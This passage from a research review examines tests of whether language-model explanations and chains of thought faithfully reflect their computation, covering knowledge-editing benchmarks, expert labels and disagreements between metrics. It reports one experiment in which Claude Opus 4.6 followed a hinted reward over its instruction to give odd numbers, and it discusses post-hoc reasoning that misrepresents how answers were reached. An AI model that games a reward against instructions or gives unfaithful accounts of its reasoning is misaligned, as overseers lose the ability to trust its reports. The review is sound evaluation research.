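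In another case, the descriptions were right about a detail absent from the prompt. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Before one reply in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Someone who compared the descriptions only with the prompt would have counted "Russian" as a confabulation.

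Denamganaï separates claims about the input, claims that can be checked against the activation alone, and claims about the whole process, such as what the model plans. Comparing a description with the text tests only claims about the input. If a description of the hummingbird question mentions a pea weighing 1 gram, a researcher would need to check whether the activation encodes that weight, whether the verbalizer got it from the activation, and whether the model used it.

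A probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on activations, can help with the first of these. Dingeto's probes scored about 6 at recovering specific facts from single activations and 18 at recovering the general subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This suggests that many details in NLA descriptions have no clear basis in the activation, although a simple probe can miss information stored in a complex form.

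To find out where the verbalizer's figure came from, the researcher has to change the model's internal state without changing the text. One could edit the model so that it stores the pea's weight as 3 grams, then use the original verbalizer to describe its activations. If the description changes to 3 grams, the figure came from the activation. If it stays at 1 gram, the verbalizer probably supplied it. Denamganaï proposes a similar design that shifts the activations in a known direction and separately checks that the shift had the intended effect.

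Testing whether the weight caused the model's answer requires an intervention like the one with the rabbit and the mouse. In that example, however, adding "mouse" to the description might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where the edit did not name the answer it produced. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but point out that the state might represent the instructions and not a belief about rewards.

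For the hummingbird question, changing 1 gram to 3 in the description and shifting the activation to match would show only that the model can use a weight at that point. The researcher would also have to suppress the original weight and see whether "yes" became less likely, then suppress an unrelated fact about peas as a control. A probe could not replace this step, because it would show only that the weight can be read from the activation. Dingeto trained a model to keep certain content readable in its activations and found that altering the activations barely changed the model's behaviour.

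## Checking the tests against cases with known answers

All the tests described so far depend on an argument about how a faithful explanation should behave. To check a test directly, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. They can try to get such explanations by changing what a model knows, by choosing tasks whose outputs show which method the model used, or by asking experts to label explanations.

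### Two false facts that give the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited models' knowledge. In their example, one model is edited so that the capital of France is Berlin, and another so that it is London. Both should answer no to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the Berlin model and unfaithful for the London model.

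A good test, applied to the Berlin model, should therefore score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one. The question mentions neither city, so the deciding fact is an added claim. Both explanations are false about the world and support the same answer in almost the same words, so a test can't tell them apart by truth or style.

The researchers measured diagnosticity, which is how often a test scores the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one. For *n* pairs and a test *F*,

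*D* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[*F*(faithful<sub>i</sub>) > *F*(unfaithful<sub>i</sub>)]

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A test that assigned scores at random, with no ties, would get about 0.5.

There were four tasks:

- Fact checking used yes-or-no questions about single facts, like the one about Paris.
- Analogy used questions such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". The answer is France whether a model relies on capitals or only on which country each city is in. The researchers changed some capitals so that only the second reason still worked.
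- Object counting asked, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two for a model that classes countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
- Multi-hop reasoning used StrategyQA questions that need several facts. One asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The edited models held that Khan had seven or eleven children instead of sixteen.

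Each cell in the table gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
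| Cutting the chain short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserting a mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

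Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it was significantly better than 0.5 in only five of its eight results. No test was significantly better than 0.5 on multi-hop reasoning.

### What a score of zero means

The zeros for counterfactual edits show only that this test did not separate the two explanations, not that it always scored the wrong one higher. The formula requires a strictly higher score, so it counts ties as failures. In the main experiments, the researchers wrote both explanations in advance, and neither would normally contain the random word that the test inserts into the question, so both pass or both fail.

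Simulatability scored almost zero for a similar reason. This version measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, and both explanations support the answer "no". Asking a new question, which the study did not do, might have distinguished them. An observer who read the Berlin explanation would expect the model to answer yes to "Is Berlin the capital of France?", which would be right for the Berlin model and wrong for the London one.

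Zaman and Srivastava also compared two ways of scoring the four tests that alter a chain of thought. Binary scoring records only whether the answer changed, while continuous scoring records how much the answer's probability changed. Continuous scoring gave higher diagnosticity in all 16 comparisons. On fact checking, the filler test's diagnosticity was 0.824 with continuous scoring and 0.008 with binary scoring.

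Much of this improvement is automatic, because continuous scores rarely tie. Even a random continuous score would reach about 0.5, so only improvement beyond 0.5 is evidence of a better test. On multi-hop reasoning, the test that cuts the chain short improved from 0.060 to 0.490, which is no better than guessing.

A fairer comparison would report ties separately. Suppose a binary test gets 8 of 100 pairs right, gets 2 wrong, and ties on 90. Its diagnosticity is 0.08, but it was right on 80 percent of the 10 pairs it separated. With half credit for ties, it would score 0.53.

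A very low continuous score, by contrast, suggests that the test scores the wrong explanation higher. With Qwen2.5 72B on object counting, the filler test scored 0.084 and the paraphrasing test 0.936. The filler test gives a higher score when the answer's probability changes a lot, while the paraphrasing test gives a higher score when it changes little. Both results could therefore occur if the model's answer is steadier when the chain matches its edited knowledge.

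### Whether the edits took hold

In the main experiments, the researchers put the new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it, rather than changing the models' weights. The question did not contain this deciding fact, but the full input did, so an explanation that cited it was not adding a claim in the strict sense.

They also tried MEMIT, a method that changes facts stored in the model's weights. On fact checking with Qwen, the score fell from 0.824 to 0.459 for the filler test and from 0.752 to 0.484 for cutting the chain short. The two tests that had scored best on this task therefore lost their high scores when the model had to supply the fact itself, the case that matters for added claims.

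The researchers report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on fact checking and conclude that the choice of method matters little. But simulatability and counterfactual edits scored close to zero with both methods, which inflates the correlation. Among the other six scores, the correlation is about −0.37. The results also depended on who wrote the explanations. When Qwen wrote its own, with the fact still in the prompt, the filler test scored 0.475 and the cutting-short test scored 0.504.

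It is also uncertain how well the edits worked. The researchers checked this by comparing the perplexity of the two explanations in each pair. Perplexity is lower for text that a model assigns a higher probability, so it should be lower for the faithful explanation after the edit. This was true for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the models had learned the real capitals so well. If an edit fails, the label "faithful" may be wrong, so Gemma's scores of 0.898 and 0.939 for CC-SHAP on analogies are hard to interpret.

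Even a successful edit may not make the model answer for the intended reason. A model edited to link France's capital with Berlin might answer no because the edit weakened its link with Paris, without retrieving Berlin. The method is still well suited to background facts. One could edit one model to store a pea's weight as 3 grams and another to store it as 5 grams. If both also store the hummingbird's weight as 2 grams, both should deny that the bird is heavier. Planting a procedure, such as carrying the one, would be much harder. MEMIT could not even handle the multi-hop facts, because it requires a rigid format of subject, relation and object.

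Training can plant preferences as well as facts. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices. From each model's choices, they estimated the weights it used, and these correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The models' reports of their weights also correlated with the weights they used. Reports from the original models were almost unrelated to the planted preferences, so the fine-tuned models were not just guessing from general knowledge.

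This experiment checked the models' reports, but models trained this way could also provide cases for checking tests of faithfulness. They would suit explanations that state a general priority, such as giving price more weight than size. They would be less useful for explanations of single choices, because the estimated weights describe a pattern across many choices.

### Tasks that give away the method

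On some tasks, a researcher can tell from the output how a model reached it, without any editing. In an invented example, a customer buys goods for £40, with £10 for delivery and a 10 percent discount. Applying the discount only to the goods gives £46, and applying it to the whole bill gives £45. If a model answers £45 but its chain of thought describes a discount on the goods alone, that step is unfaithful. The step that reads the prices from the question may still be faithful, so a researcher can label each step as well as the whole chain.

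Labels of this kind don't depend on whether an edit worked or how convincing the chain sounds, and they are especially good for checking claims about procedure. But they require a task where different methods lead to different outputs. The hummingbird question doesn't qualify, because comparing two weights and relying on the size of birds both lead to "yes". Neither does 36 + 59, because carrying the one and Claude's two parallel paths both lead to 95. Many everyday explanations with added facts involve tasks like these, and a test that does well on tasks where the output reveals the method may do worse on them.

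### Labels from expert readers

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had two experts in language-model reasoning label 1,183 chains of thought from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts judged 389 of them unfaithful. Because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning, they looked for visible signs of two problems. One was post-hoc reasoning, in which a chain seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, for instance by discussing only the evidence in its favour. The other was a broken chain, in which steps are missing, irrelevant or contradictory. Their instructions stated that a chain with factual errors could still be faithful.

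The annotators' final agreement was high (kappa 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the domain), but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Agreement also shows only that they applied the same criteria, not that the criteria detect unfaithfulness. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against judging faithfulness by reading.

In one labelled example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The model's explanation traced the word to a Greek word for deep sleep, and the model correctly answered that it did not stand for anything. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, although the printed steps contain no obvious reversal. The etymology is an added claim, and the text does not show whether the model used it.

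Shen and colleagues compared nine detection methods and two simple baselines with the labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful) with recall *R* (the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the four models. The judge is a language model that reads the whole chain.

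| Domain | Random guessing | Cutting the chain short | Inserting a mistake | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 31.0 | 41.8 | 40.2 | 67.1 |
| Algebra | 25.5 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 59.3 |
| Common misconceptions | 35.2 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 62.3 |
| Biomedicine | 37.1 | 48.8 | 41.3 | 60.4 |

The judge did best in every domain, but this may be partly circular. The paper's judge prompt describes the same two problems the annotators looked for, so a judge could match their labels without detecting anything about the model's computation.

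Shen and colleagues conclude that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in misconceptions and biomedicine, the two domains that depend most on knowledge. They report that all methods scored consistently lower there, but their results are mixed. The judge's lowest average was for algebra, and cutting the chain short worked best in biomedicine.

The raw scores are misleading, though, because random guessing gets a higher F1 where unfaithful chains are more common. The judge scored 36 points above random guessing in logic and 34 in algebra, but only 27 on misconceptions and 23 in biomedicine. The test that inserts a mistake scored 27 points above random guessing in algebra and 4 in biomedicine. The test that cuts the chain short still shows no such pattern.

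This difference is to be expected. Each step in algebra usually depends on the one before, so a mistake in one tends to change the answer. In a chain full of background facts, the researchers point out, an edit often affects a minor step and leaves the answer unchanged. The model may also still have the original fact in its weights. Added facts are also harder for readers to judge, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can invent something plausible, whereas a missing step in algebra is easy to see. Expert labels are therefore least dependable for added facts.

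### When tests disagree

Without known answers, researchers can still check whether different tests agree. Dhaini and colleagues scored the same free-text explanations in two ways, using their own check based on an edited explanation and the average of three measures. On ECQA, the two scores gave conflicting labels to 48.3 percent of explanations, averaged over four models. Across all six datasets, the rate was 50.4 percent, about the rate expected if labels were assigned by coin toss.

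Some of this disagreement comes from the cut-off. The composite score runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers labelled an explanation faithful if it reached the 75th percentile for its model and dataset, which was supposed to select roughly the top quarter. But on ECQA, an average of 104 out of 310 explanations were faithful only according to the composite score, so at least a third must have reached the cut-off. Many explanations probably had exactly the cut-off score.

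The contents of the composite score are a bigger problem. One of its three measures is almost the same as the test that the composite disagrees with. Another has the model write questions based on the explanation, then checks whether the explanation answers them. "A pea weighs 1 gram" answers "How much does a pea weigh?", whether or not the model used that figure. Stating the added claims clearly can therefore raise an explanation's score.

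Tests can disagree without any of them being faulty. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the usual definition of faithfulness leaves several choices open, including what an explanation is taken to claim about the model. They prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For a film review, one highlight might score 0.02 on sufficiency and 0.25 on comprehensiveness, and another 0.10 and 0.40 (the second pair is invented). The first highlight contains nearly enough evidence for the prediction on its own, but the model depends more on the second.

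Their analysis covers highlights and importance scores for parts of the input, but the argument also applies to added claims. "A pea weighs 1 gram" could mean that the model stores this figure, that it used the figure, or that a different figure would have changed its answer. Tests of these three claims can give different results and all be correct. Shanklin and colleagues suggest choosing between criteria according to the explanation's purpose, such as telling a loan applicant the main reasons for a refusal, as US law requires. Choosing by purpose doesn't help if a test is meant to identify the fact a model used but can't distinguish Berlin from London.

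Tests can also conflict when researchers train a model on one of them. Sun and colleagues trained models this way using the FaithMATE framework, and found the sharpest conflict between the mistake-insertion and paraphrasing tests. Training on mistake insertion worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 comparisons. They suggest this is because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the chain changes, while the other tests that alter the chain reward it for changing its answer.

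They also merged versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on different tests. Merging the versions trained on cutting short and on filler raised the cutting-short score from 0.121 to 0.376 and the filler score from 0.155 to 0.380. The paraphrasing score, which should be close to zero, moved from −0.022 to −0.040. The merged model depended more on the text of its chains but was also slightly more sensitive to harmless rewording.

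Scores on different tests can improve together for reasons other than faithfulness. Cutting a chain of thought short and replacing it with filler both remove text, so any training that makes a model depend more on its chain will probably raise the scores on both tests. Sun and colleagues say they do not claim to validate the tests, because there is no gold standard to compare them with.

Their example of an improved explanation also contains few added claims to test. Both before and after training, Qwen2.5 7B chose a spa trip when asked for a good strategy to improve health. Before training, its chain of thought included the claim that a spa's main benefits might not amount to better health, which undermined its answer. After training, it included the fact that rest is good for health, which the researchers had supplied with the question.
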